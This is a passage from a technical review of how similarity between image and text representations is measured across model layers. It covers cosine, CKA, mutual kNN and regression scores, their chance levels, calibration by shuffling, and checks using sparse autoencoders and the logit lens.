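Averaging the vectors of several captions of the same image raised the scores. Each image had up to 15 captions, some of them paraphrases from a Gemini model, and vision-to-language scores levelled off at about ten. Averaging the vectors of several images generated for one caption mainly raised language-to-vision scores, which levelled off at about seven images. With shuffled pairs, scores stayed around 0 however many vectors were averaged.

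Averaging would produce this pattern even if nothing about the models' agreement changed. Suppose each caption coordinate is the sum of a part with variance 1, which the image predicts perfectly, and a wording part with variance 3, which differs independently between captions. Averaging $k$ captions reduces the wording variance to $3/k$, so the best possible correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1+3/k}} .$$

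The score is 0.50 for one caption, 0.79 for five, 0.88 for ten and 0.91 for fifteen. He, Trott and Khosla also suggest that averaging removes noise specific to one modality. Averaging helped even when the captions were scrambled or had only nouns, which fits that explanation.

The number of captions per image therefore needs to be constant across a layer-wise curve. The gain at each layer could still be useful, because it indicates how much of the caption vector at that layer depends on wording.

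### A directed score based on neighbours

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, measured asymmetry without fitting a map. Their score, the information imbalance, finds each sample's nearest neighbour in one space and looks up how close that neighbour is in the other:

$$\Delta(X\to Y)=\frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{Y}_{i,j^*(i)} .$$

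Here $j^*(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of sample $i$ in $X$, and $r^Y_{i,j}$ is the rank of sample $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in $Y$. The score is near 0 if $X$ predicts the neighbours in $Y$ and near 1 if it contains no information about them. A score of 0.10 with 1,000 samples means that the nearest neighbour in $X$ is on average about the 50th nearest in $Y$, compared with about the 500th by chance. Mutual kNN with $k=10$ counts a neighbour at rank 11 as a miss, whereas information imbalance penalises it only slightly.

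The parabola $y=x^2$ illustrates the asymmetry. Two points with similar $x$ always have similar $y$, but two points with similar $y$ may have $x$ values of opposite sign. So $x$ predicts the neighbours in $y$ better than $y$ predicts the neighbours in $x$.

Acevedo and colleagues joined the five captions of each Flickr30k image into one text. They took caption vectors from about 60% of the way through DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and compared them with every layer of several vision models. They also measured how well each vision model's layers matched different photographs of the same class of object.

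| Vision model | Best layer for captions | Captions to images | Images to captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-large | Last | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Image-gpt-large, which predicts an image pixel by pixel | About 40% depth | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The layers that worked best for captions also worked best for matching photographs of the same class. This makes it more likely that the position of the peak reflects where each vision model represents object categories, rather than a peculiarity of the captions. It also means that not all vision models peak in the middle layers, since DINOv2 and image-gpt-large, which were trained differently, peak at different depths.

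CLIP's image and text encoders reached about 0.25, with flatter curves and less asymmetry. When Acevedo and colleagues kept only captions short enough for CLIP's text encoder, CLIP improved to 0.18, still worse than the 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 on the same images.

Like He, Trott and Khosla, Acevedo and colleagues found that text predicted images better than images predicted text. The agreement is encouraging because the two scores work so differently. But the asymmetry could be partly due to the captions, since five joined captions describe an image more fully than one, or to model size, since DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than DINOv2. They leave a direct comparison between information imbalance and linear maps to future work.

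### An earlier test with a working language model

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected image encoders to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, through a single linear layer. They trained only that layer, using captioned images and adjusting it according to how well GPT-J produced the right caption. The layer therefore had to produce inputs that led GPT-J to describe the image, but those inputs did not have to match the vectors of real text.

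The next table shows the results for four encoders. CIDEr-D measures how closely a generated caption matches captions written by people, and higher scores are better. The last column gives the share of animal photographs whose caption named the right animal.

| Image encoder | Pretraining | CIDEr-D on NoCaps | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | None | 5.0 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | Images only | 18.9 | 13% |
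| NF-ResNet50 | Classifying images | 28.5 | 43% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 43.9 | 59% |

Captions made with BEIT were often wrong, but when they named the wrong animal, it was on average about as closely related to the right one as in the mistakes made with CLIP. Given four worked examples, GPT-J answered 31.7% of questions about images correctly with BEIT and 37.0% with no image. The linear map carried over broad visual properties from BEIT but not enough detail to help GPT-J answer questions.

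GPT-J had to produce text from the image information, so these results are stronger evidence than a regression score that a language model can use such information. They are weaker evidence that the original spaces are alike, because GPT-J has many nonlinear layers after the map. Merullo and colleagues also note that it can fill in likely details once it recognises one object, such as a sandcastle on a beach.

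Gideoni and colleagues, however, argue that typical vision and language representations cannot be linearly aligned. The two findings are compatible, since a linear map can transfer enough information to generate a caption while leaving much of the vectors' structure unmatched.

### More dimensions than samples

Many hidden states have more coordinates than the study has pairs. With 1,000 pairs and five folds, each map has 800 training pairs, while BLOOMZ-3B's hidden states have 2,560 coordinates. Without a penalty, a map from 2,560 linearly independent coordinates to any target would normally fit all 800 training pairs exactly, even with shuffled captions.

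Overfitting begins well before that point. If 400 normally distributed predictors have no relation to the target, ordinary regression on 800 pairs explains about half of the training variance on average. On new pairs its $R^2$ is about −1, meaning its mean squared error is about twice that of predicting the mean. Testing on held-out pairs reveals the overfitting, and a well-chosen ridge penalty reduces it by shrinking the weights until the predictions are close to the mean. Kornblith and colleagues compute their version of $R^2$ without a held-out set, so it can't reveal this overfitting.

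Even a proper held-out score depends on how easy the map is to learn from the available pairs. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) shows that the error of ridge regression depends on how the predictor's variance is spread over its directions, how well those directions match the target, and the number of training samples. A layer-wise curve could therefore rise without any gain in information if useful information moves from directions of variance 0.01 to directions of variance 1, which ridge regression can use more easily with 800 pairs. Repeating the fit with half the training pairs can test for this. If the score drops much more at some layers than at others, sample size is affecting the shape of the curve.

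### Outlier coordinates in regression

Outlier coordinates matter most when they are in the target. Suppose the target has 100 coordinates, one with variance 900 and the others with variance 1. If the map predicts the large coordinate perfectly and misses the others, $R^2$ is 900/999, or 0.90. If it predicts the other 99 perfectly and misses the large one, $R^2$ is 0.10. The correlation averaged over coordinates is 0.01 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

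In averaged caption vectors, a spike from a sink token varies with caption length. If people write longer captions for busier scenes, an image vector could predict that coordinate, and a high $R^2$ might mostly reflect caption length. Standardising the target or averaging the correlations prevents one coordinate from dominating. But both give noisy coordinates with little variance the same weight as the rest, so it is useful to report $R^2$ alongside the average correlation. A large difference between them is a reason to look at individual coordinates.

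Ridge regression gives an outlier coordinate in the predictor an advantage because even a tiny weight on it has a large effect. With $n=\lambda=800$, a coordinate of variance 900 keeps 99.9% of its weight, compared with 50% for a coordinate of variance 1. Standardising the predictor removes this advantage.

### Information that the model may not use

A high held-out score shows that a linear map can recover one representation from the other, but the network may still represent images and text in different directions. Suppose a VLM stores image content in coordinates 1–50 and the same content from captions in coordinates 51–100. Each representation then predicts the other perfectly, even though the cosine similarity between an image and its caption is 0. A later layer that detects "dog" only from coordinates 51–100 would respond to the word but not to a photograph of a dog.

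Procrustes analysis is a stricter test because it allows only a rotation between the two spaces, whereas regression allows any linear map (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026). Procrustes analysis would still give a perfect score in the example, because a rotation can exchange the two groups of coordinates.

Neuroscientists have used regression scores for years to compare neural networks with brains, and have debated what high scores mean. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* that the field used predictivity as a proxy for model quality and then overfitted to it. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. They describe a case in which the most predictive models did not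 match key properties of the neural circuit. In their view, the scores mostly reflect which representations suit linear regression.

Later experiments support part of this warning. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) changed the weights of one image model while keeping its function fixed. The model's score for predicting neurons in a macaque's visual cortex ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a spread of 0.101, on the images and recording sites used to guide the changes. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different regression scores, although the spread was only 0.039 on held-out images and sites.

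*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) optimised similarity scores directly and found that a high score did not guarantee that a representation encoded task information in the way the neural data did. The problem was especially severe for CKA, but it also affected some forms of cross-validated, regularised regression. Held-out testing protects against overfitting to particular samples, but it does not rule out high scores for representations that encode task information differently.

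These studies concern brains, where recordings are noisy and researchers can't inspect every neuron. The closest parallel in image-text work is comparing many models or layers and treating the one with the highest predictivity as the place where images and text share meaning.

### Four changes to a perfect copy

The differences between the four scores are easiest to see with synthetic vectors. Suppose each sample has 100 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are many more samples than coordinates. The "captions" start as copies of the "images", so all four scores are 1. We then change only the captions. Mutual kNN uses cosine neighbours, and the regression includes an intercept and a negligible penalty.

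Rotating each pair of coordinates by 90° turns $(a,b)$ into $(-b,a)$. The dot product with the original is $-ab+ba=0$, so the cosine falls to 0. As Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, rotations preserve all distances and angles between samples, so CKA and mutual kNN stay at 1. The regression score is also 1, because a rotation is a linear map that regression can fit exactly.

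If we add the same offset, a vector of length 30, to every caption vector, CKA and linear regression still score 1 between the original and shifted captions. CKA subtracts the offset when it centres the captions, and regression absorbs it in the intercept. Cosine similarity is affected. A typical caption vector has length 10, and if it is at right angles to the offset, its cosine with its shifted copy is $10/\sqrt{10^2+30^2}=0.32$. Without centring, the offset can also change which captions are nearest by cosine, so mutual kNN can fall below 1.

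**One coordinate enlarged.** Multiply one coordinate by 30. For a sample whose coordinates all have magnitude 1, the cosine is

$$\frac{30+99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{900+99}}=0.41 .$$

The caption variances are now 900 for one coordinate and 1 for the other 99, so CKA is

$$\frac{900+99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{900^2+99}}=0.11 .$$

The enlarged coordinate contributes 900 times its original product to the dot product between two captions, while the other 99 products add up to a number with a standard deviation of about 10. That coordinate therefore largely determines the neighbours, and mutual kNN falls. Regression still scores 1 because it can multiply or divide the coordinate by 30.

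**General invertible linear map.** Multiply 50 coordinates by 10, then turn pairs of coordinates by 90° as before, pairing only coordinates with the same scale. The cosine is again 0, though another map could give a different value. CKA is

$$\frac{50\times100+50\times1}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{50\times100^2+50\times1^2}}=0.71 .$$

Half of the coordinates now determine almost all of the similarities between captions, so the neighbour lists change and mutual kNN falls below 1. Regression can recover the map in one direction and its inverse in the other, so the score is 1 in both directions.

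The regression scores stay at 1 only because the copy is perfect. With an imperfect copy, enlarging a target coordinate raises $R^2$ if that coordinate is well predicted and lowers it if it is badly predicted. With few samples or a large penalty, changes to the predictor also affect the scores.

| Score | Rotation | Offset | One coordinate enlarged | General invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
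| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0 in this example |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.71 in this example |
| Mutual kNN, cosine neighbours | 1 | Can fall below 1 | Well below 1 | Below 1 |
| Linear predictivity, either direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

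## Chance levels and the search over layers

All four scores equal 1 for a perfect copy, but not all equal 0 for unrelated vectors. With 1,024 images and 1,024 unrelated captions, linear CKA can be 0.8, while mutual kNN with ten neighbours is about 0.01. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with its chance level, which is its average value when images and captions are unrelated.

### Why unrelated vectors can have a CKA of 0.8

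Suppose $n$ image vectors and $n$ caption vectors each consist of $d$ independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In the two tables of dot products that CKA compares, each diagonal entry is the dot product of a vector with itself, which is a sum of $d$ squares and so is close to $d$. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated vectors, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt d$.

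When CKA multiplies the tables entry by entry, the off-diagonal products are negative about as often as positive and largely cancel out, but the $n$ diagonal products are all about $d^2$, so the total is about $nd^2$. Each table has a squared length of about $nd^2$ from the diagonal plus $n^2d$ from the other entries. Centring changes little when $n$ is large, so

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

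With $d=4{,}096$ and $n=1{,}024$, the chance level $d/(n+d)$ is 0.8. It is high because every sample is similar to itself in both tables, whatever the data. If the widths differ, the chance level is the geometric mean of $d_x/(n+d_x)$ and $d_y/(n+d_y)$. With the same $n$, this is 0.63 for an image model of width 1,024 and a language model of width 4,096.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) demonstrated the effect by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose with the number of columns. The formula gives 0.07 for the narrowest matrix and 0.71 for the widest.

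The inflation remains even when images and captions are related. If the chance level is $c$ and the true CKA is $s$, the measured score in this random setting is about $c+(1-c)s$. With $c=0.8$, true values of 0 and 0.5 become 0.8 and 0.9, so a difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, with a fixed number of samples, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, even if the true value is much lower.

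Mutual kNN doesn't have this problem, because a sample is never on its own list of neighbours. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width. The next table gives the chance levels for the scores covered so far.

| Score | Chance level | With 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of matched pairs | Average cosine over all pairs | Depends on the mean vectors |
| Matched minus mismatched cosine | 0 | 0 |
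| Linear CKA, $d$ independent coordinates | $d/(n+d)$ | 0.80 for $d=4{,}096$ |
| Mutual kNN, $k=10$ | $k/(n-1)$ | 0.01 |
| Cycle-kNN, $k=10$ | At most about $1-(1-\frac{k}{n-1})^k$ | Up to 0.09 |
| Linear predictivity, held-out correlation | About 0 | About 0 |
| Linear predictivity, held-out $R^2$ | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The cycle-kNN row uses the definition in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which counts a sample as a success if it is among the ten image neighbours of at least one of its ten caption neighbours. The chance level is much higher than for mutual kNN because each sample has ten ways to succeed.

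### Chance levels that change with depth

The coordinates of real hidden states are correlated, so the vectors vary in far fewer effective directions than they have coordinates. If the participation ratio $D$ (the effective number of directions) is the same for images and captions, and all vectors have similar lengths, the same derivation gives a chance level of about $D/(n+D)$.

| Effective dimensions $D$ | CKA by chance, 1,024 pairs | CKA by chance, 10,000 pairs |
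|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

When Maniparambil and colleagues shuffled all the captions in a set of 5,000 image-caption pairs, CKA was 0.01. This chance level corresponds to very roughly 50 effective dimensions. It would have been 0.17 if 1,024 dimensions had all counted equally.

A VLM's hidden states have the same width at every layer, but $D$ can vary greatly. If one direction dominates the middle layers and $D$ is 4 there but 300 near the output, unrelated images and captions would have a CKA of 0.004 in the middle and 0.23 at the end. A reader could mistake this rise for evidence that the model gradually relates images to text.

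Murphy and colleagues found a rising curve of this kind when they compared brains with image classifiers. They computed CKA between brain recordings from people looking at photographs and each layer of two convolutional networks. CKA rose over the layers of both networks, even when they shuffled the recordings so that each one was paired with the wrong photograph. The correct order scored slightly higher than the shuffled one with functional MRI, but the two were equal with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields.

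In real networks, width still affects the chance level, even though not every coordinate contributes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared vision models of different widths on the same 1,024 images. The chance level, measured as the score that shuffled data rarely exceeded, rose with the combined width of the two models (correlation 0.88). Neither width nor a formula predicts the chance level accurately enough to correct a particular curve, so researchers need to measure it at every layer.

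### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, an obvious correction is to leave it out. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal of both tables to zero. Ordinary centring would put values back there, so the method uses a modified version called U-centring:

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{\sum_l K_{il}}{n-2}-\frac{\sum_l K_{lj}}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_{l,m}K_{lm}}{(n-1)(n-2)}\qquad (i\neq j),$$

with $\tilde K_{ii}=0$. Debiased CKA is the cosine similarity between the two U-centred tables. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 on average for unrelated data.

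In the brain comparison by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA was near zero at every layer for random and shuffled recordings. It was small but positive for functional MRI in the correct order. It also reproduced a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas match early layers of the network and later areas match later layers.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares ordinary and debiased CKA on averaged token vectors from language models. Adding random noise of equal strength in every direction raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA, even though noise cannot make two representations agree better. The noise probably raised ordinary CKA by increasing the number of effective dimensions, and with it the chance level.

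Debiasing does not correct for features that a researcher hasn't recorded. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied recordings of a few hundred neurons from a much larger population. If the population has $D$ effective dimensions and the researcher records $Q$ neurons on each side, debiased CKA is too low by a factor of about

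$$\frac{1}{1+(D-1)/Q}.$$

For $D=300$ and $Q=200$, two perfectly matching populations would score only 0.40. Chun and colleagues therefore dispute the view that debiasing removes CKA's dependence on the number of features. In their analysis, it does so only when the true CKA is 0. They derive an estimator that corrects for both missing neurons and limited samples, though a small bias remains because it still divides one estimate by the square root of others.

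This rarely matters for a layer-wise curve, because researchers can read every coordinate of a hidden state, but it would matter if they kept only a random subset to save memory.

Debiasing corrects only the average, so a debiased score of 0.03 may still be due to chance, and the method provides no threshold for deciding whether it is. Mutual kNN has the same limitation, despite its low chance level. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* uses mutual kNN only as a secondary check, because the score is noisy in small datasets and depends on the choice of $k$. One of its small datasets, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 questions, so with $k=10$ the chance level is already 0.05.

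### The highest of many scores

Comparing 24 image layers with 32 text layers gives 768 scores. If the images and captions are unrelated, an average of about 38 scores will still exceed a threshold that each has a 5% chance of exceeding. Reporting only the highest score makes chance results more misleading, because the highest of many noisy scores is nearly always above their average.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that the expected maximum of $M$ chance scores is at most their common mean plus a multiple of $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $\sigma$ describes how much each score varies. The bound holds even when the scores are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to choose from, which gives them an advantage.

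The size of the effect depends mainly on the number of samples. The next table gives approximate values for mutual kNN with $k=10$, treating samples and layer pairs as independent, so the last column is probably too high for real networks.

| Image-caption pairs | Chance level | Standard deviation | Expected highest of 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.130 |
| 1,024 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

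With 1,024 pairs, choosing the best layers cannot explain the highest mutual kNN score that Huh and colleagues reported, 0.16. Searching over layers can inflate ordinary CKA more, because its chance level differs between layers. In the example where $D$ ranges from 4 to 300, the search would select the layers with the most effective dimensions, and the maximum would be about 0.23 without any real similarity.

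A statement such as "similarity peaks at layer 17" also involves selecting the layer with the highest score, even if the paper shows the whole curve. If eleven consecutive layers all have a true score of 0.14, and sampling adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each, the highest measured score will be about 0.148 on average, and each layer is equally likely to be the peak.

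One remedy is to choose the layer using half of the image-caption pairs and report its score on the other half. To find out how certain the choice of layer is, researchers can repeat the analysis on many random subsets and count how often each layer scores highest. The subsets should all be the same size, since the chance level depends on it. Each should also be drawn without replacement, because two copies of a pair are nearest neighbours in both spaces and raise the score.

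### Calibrating the maximum by shuffling

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a correction for both the chance level and the search over layers. The correction works for any score and does not need a formula for the chance level.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, or whatever other summary the study will report.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image has a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers of the language model.
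3. Recompute every score and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Put the real maximum and all the shuffled ones in order, and take the value about 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$.
6. Rescale the real maximum $T$ to

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A perfect score remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. The rescaling also largely undoes the compression that a high chance level causes. With a threshold of 0.8, a CKA of 0.9 becomes 0.5, which is the true value in the earlier example.

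Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. If each layer were shuffled separately, the chance scores would vary independently and their maximum would usually be higher than in the real search, so the test would miss some real similarity. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum produces false positives instead. In simulations with unrelated data, these maxima rose with the number of layers, whereas jointly calibrated maxima did not.

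The $p$-value is the share of maxima, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. With 500 shuffles it cannot be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002. The paper recommends at least 200 shuffles, which take little time for CKA and mutual kNN because shuffling only rearranges existing tables and neighbour lists. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 for mutual kNN.

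The procedure also works for the peak of a single layer-wise curve. But if the chance level differs a lot between layers, nearly all the shuffled maxima will come from the layers with the highest chance level, and real similarity at other layers may not exceed them. Subtracting each layer's average shuffled score from the real and shuffled curves before taking the maximum reduces this problem.

A significant maximum means that images and captions are related at some layer, but not that the peak layer is better than the layers around it. The split into halves or the random subsets can be used to test whether it is better.

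### The test on 204 model pairs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applied the calibration to the original convergence claim, using the same 1,024 WIT pairs as Huh and colleagues. The study compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 model pairs, and took the maximum similarity over layers for each. The wider model in each pair often had more dimensions than there were samples, up to eight times as many.

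The next table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models, before and after calibration.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual kNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Cycle-kNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |

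More capable language models tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties raise the CKA expected by chance. Much of the apparent convergence in CKA therefore came from model size. Mutual kNN was hardly affected, as expected from its low chance level.

The drop in debiased CKA from 0.65 to −0.01 is harder to explain. Debiasing had already removed the diagonal, so width alone is unlikely to account for it. The search over layers probably contributes, but it should add very little with 1,024 well-behaved samples. A few extreme samples in some layers could make the shuffled scores vary much more, though the paper does not test this explanation.

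The calibrated CKA scores were not zero, and all 204 pairs had a $p$-value below 0.05 for both CKA and mutual kNN, with most near the minimum of 0.002. Images and captions therefore have some similarity under both scores, but CKA's increase with capability largely disappears after calibration. The conclusion about capability is less certain than it would be with 204 independent pairs, because the pairs include only 12 language models. If the effective sample size is 12, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8.

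### Neighbours, distances and spanning trees

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concludes that models converge on neighbours but not on distances, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The evidence about distances comes mainly from RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1, which fell from close to 1 before calibration to about 0 afterwards.

That bandwidth is probably too narrow to test distances. Koepke and colleagues found that in DINOv2, the cosine between an image and its nearest neighbour in the same dataset averaged 0.80. For vectors of length 1, this is a squared distance of 0.4, which gives a kernel value of $\exp(-0.4/0.02)$, or about two billionths. Nearly every entry off the diagonal is then effectively zero, so the table for images contains almost no information about distances. This would also explain the high uncalibrated score. At a bandwidth of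 0.5, the same neighbour has a kernel value of 0.45, and the study did find significant similarity, although it no longer rose steadily with capability.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Mutual kNN compares the identities of each item's close neighbours, whereas CKA compares numerical similarities across the whole dataset. The two measures therefore differ in both scale and the kind of information they compare, so a difference between their results cannot show which of these matters.

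To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a score that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all samples with the smallest total length. One way to build it is to go through the possible links from shortest to longest and keep each one that joins two groups not yet connected. For 1,024 samples, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that the image and caption trees have in common. The share expected by chance is $2/n$ for $n$ samples, or about two links.

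They repeated the test on the 204 model pairs with the same kind of calibration. Tree overlap was significant for every pair and generally rose with capability. It ranked the pairs almost exactly as mutual kNN did (rank correlation 0.968). They conclude that convergence in relations between samples extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the global structure.

The tree is less global than this suggests, because it links every sample to its nearest neighbour. Two samples can share such a link, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. A high correlation with mutual kNN is therefore unsurprising. You et al. acknowledge that individual links can be short, and use "global" to mean that together the links connect the whole dataset. Counting only the common links that join separate clusters would be a stronger test of their claim.

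Their evidence on distances is more informative. They scaled each space by its 90th-percentile distance, then kept the common links but gave each one less weight the more its length differed between the two spaces. A tolerance $t$ determines how quickly the weight falls. The next table gives the average calibrated score as a share of the unweighted score, along with the weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10%.

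| Tolerance $t$ | Weight at a 10% difference | Mutual kNN that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance must lower the score, so we can conclude little from the decline alone. The shares that remain at the first two tolerances suggest that the distances typically differ by roughly 10–20%. This is fairly close, though distances between neighbours may fall within a narrow range even in unrelated spaces. More relevantly, the increase with capability also weakened as the tolerance got stricter, for both neighbours and trees.

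The general pattern was the same when cosine similarity replaced distance, and in a test on 143 pairs of video and language models. However, both studies used the same 1,024 WIT pairs and the same models, so the main test is not an independent replication.

The two studies support the claim that image and text representations converge more clearly on which items are neighbours than on how far away those neighbours are. They don't show that distances are unrelated across images and text, or that the agreement is only local.

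### What shuffling assumes

Shuffling gives a valid chance level only if the samples are exchangeable, which means that any caption could have been paired with any image if the two were unrelated. Datasets with several captions per image violate this. For example, 200 photographs with five captions each make 1,000 pairs, with every photograph appearing five times. With $k=4$, the nearest neighbours of a photograph are its four other copies. If the five captions of each photograph are also closest to one another, mutual kNN is 1.

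Moving each set of five captions to a different photograph would leave the score at 1, so the score is not evidence that the captions fit the images. Shuffling all 1,000 captions individually breaks up the sets and gives a chance level of 0.004, which makes the score look highly significant. If the sets are kept whole and shuffled, the chance level is 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends this kind of restricted shuffle for grouped samples. Using one caption per image also solves the problem. The same problem can arise with frames from one video or several images from one article.

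With a thousand image-text pairs, even a small difference from chance can also be statistically significant. For a single pair of layers, a mutual kNN score of 0.013 would be about three standard deviations above chance, although only 13 in 1,000 neighbours would be shared, instead of the 10 expected by chance.

A score above chance can come from trivial connections between images and captions, because shuffling breaks those along with all the others. Caption length can mislead here, as it can in regression. A vision model that groups images by visual clutter and a language model that groups captions by length may share some neighbours even if their representations don't agree about what an image shows. Researchers can test for this by shuffling only among captions of similar length. The shuffled scores then include the effect of length, so a higher score from the unshuffled pairs must have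 some other cause.

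## Checking similarity curves against other tests

Even a score well above chance can rise or fall with depth for reasons unrelated to what images and captions have in common, so it helps to compare the curve with tests that do not use that score. Some of these tests break image tokens into features learned from text, or translate them into words. Others create an image to match a word, or change hidden states while the model runs. Studies using these tests disagree about where alignment occurs, with some placing it in the middle to late layers and others at layer 1 or even at the input.

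### Features learned from text

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether image tokens consist of the same features as text. They trained only a linear layer connecting a CLIP image encoder to a language model, Gemma-2-2b-it. Because the language model stayed the same, they could use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on its text representations, one for each layer.

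Since a sparse autoencoder rebuilds each hidden state from a few learned features, one trained on text should rebuild image tokens accurately if they consist of text features. For $N$ image tokens $v_i$ at layer $\ell$ and an autoencoder with $M$ features, Venhoff and colleagues measured the reconstruction error and the share of active features:

$$E_\ell=\frac1N\sum_i\|v_i-\text{SAE}_\ell(v_i)\|^2,\qquad S_\ell=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_i(\text{active features for }v_i).$$

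They used 5,000 examples for these two measures, with text-only prompts as a baseline. For a third measure, they took the three most active features for each of 1,000 images, leaving out features that are active on many inputs. They then asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of these features strongly matched something in the image.

In the middle to late layers, the error and the share of active features fell, and the descriptions matched more of the images. All three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are fully mapped onto language features at that depth and misaligned in earlier layers.

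Three measures agree, which is good evidence that image and text representations are aligned from layer 18 in this model. The evidence that they are misaligned in earlier layers is weaker, because the autoencoder's reconstruction error covers the whole vector, not just its content. For example, an image token might have a content part of length 1, made of text features, and a perpendicular part of length 3 that all image tokens share and text lacks. An autoencoder that reconstructs only the content part would recover all the content but leave 90% of the squared length unexplained.

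Wybitul and colleagues object that reconstruction error and sparsity are indirect and do not test specific concepts. The feature descriptions partly answer this objection, but Venhoff and colleagues did not compare them with mismatched images. A feature for "people", for example, would match many photographs.

Another problem is that each autoencoder represents text at only one layer. An image token at layer 2 might resemble text at layer 10, and it would then have a high error with the layer 2 autoencoder even if the layer 10 autoencoder could rebuild it well.

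### Image tokens decoded into words

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by an unembedding matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to earlier layers. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For 170 COCO images with large objects, they measured the share of an object's patches whose highest-scoring token was its class name. At the best layer for each image, this share averaged 23.7%, and the best layer averaged 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share averaged 6.5% and the best layer 25.1 of 29, although a few patches matched even in early layers.

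Since these figures use the best layer for each image, the rate at any fixed layer is probably lower. However, the count excludes correct descriptions other than the class name. For example, some patches of a patterned sweater decoded to "cross" and "diam", which is probably the start of "diamond".

Venhoff et al. and Wybitul et al. object that the logit lens favours late layers, because the unembedding matrix fits only the coordinates that the model uses near its output. If a network stored "dog" in one set of coordinates until layer 20, then moved it to the coordinates that fit the matrix, the logit lens would not detect it before layer 21, even though the earlier layers also stored it.

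Palacios and colleagues observed this delay in the last token of multiple-choice prompts. In LLaVA-7B, a linear classifier could extract the answer by around layer 14 about as accurately as the full model, but logit lens accuracy increased only in later layers.

The logit lens can also produce the next word instead of a description. In one image, Krojer and colleagues found that the patch showing the word "couch" decoded to "potato".

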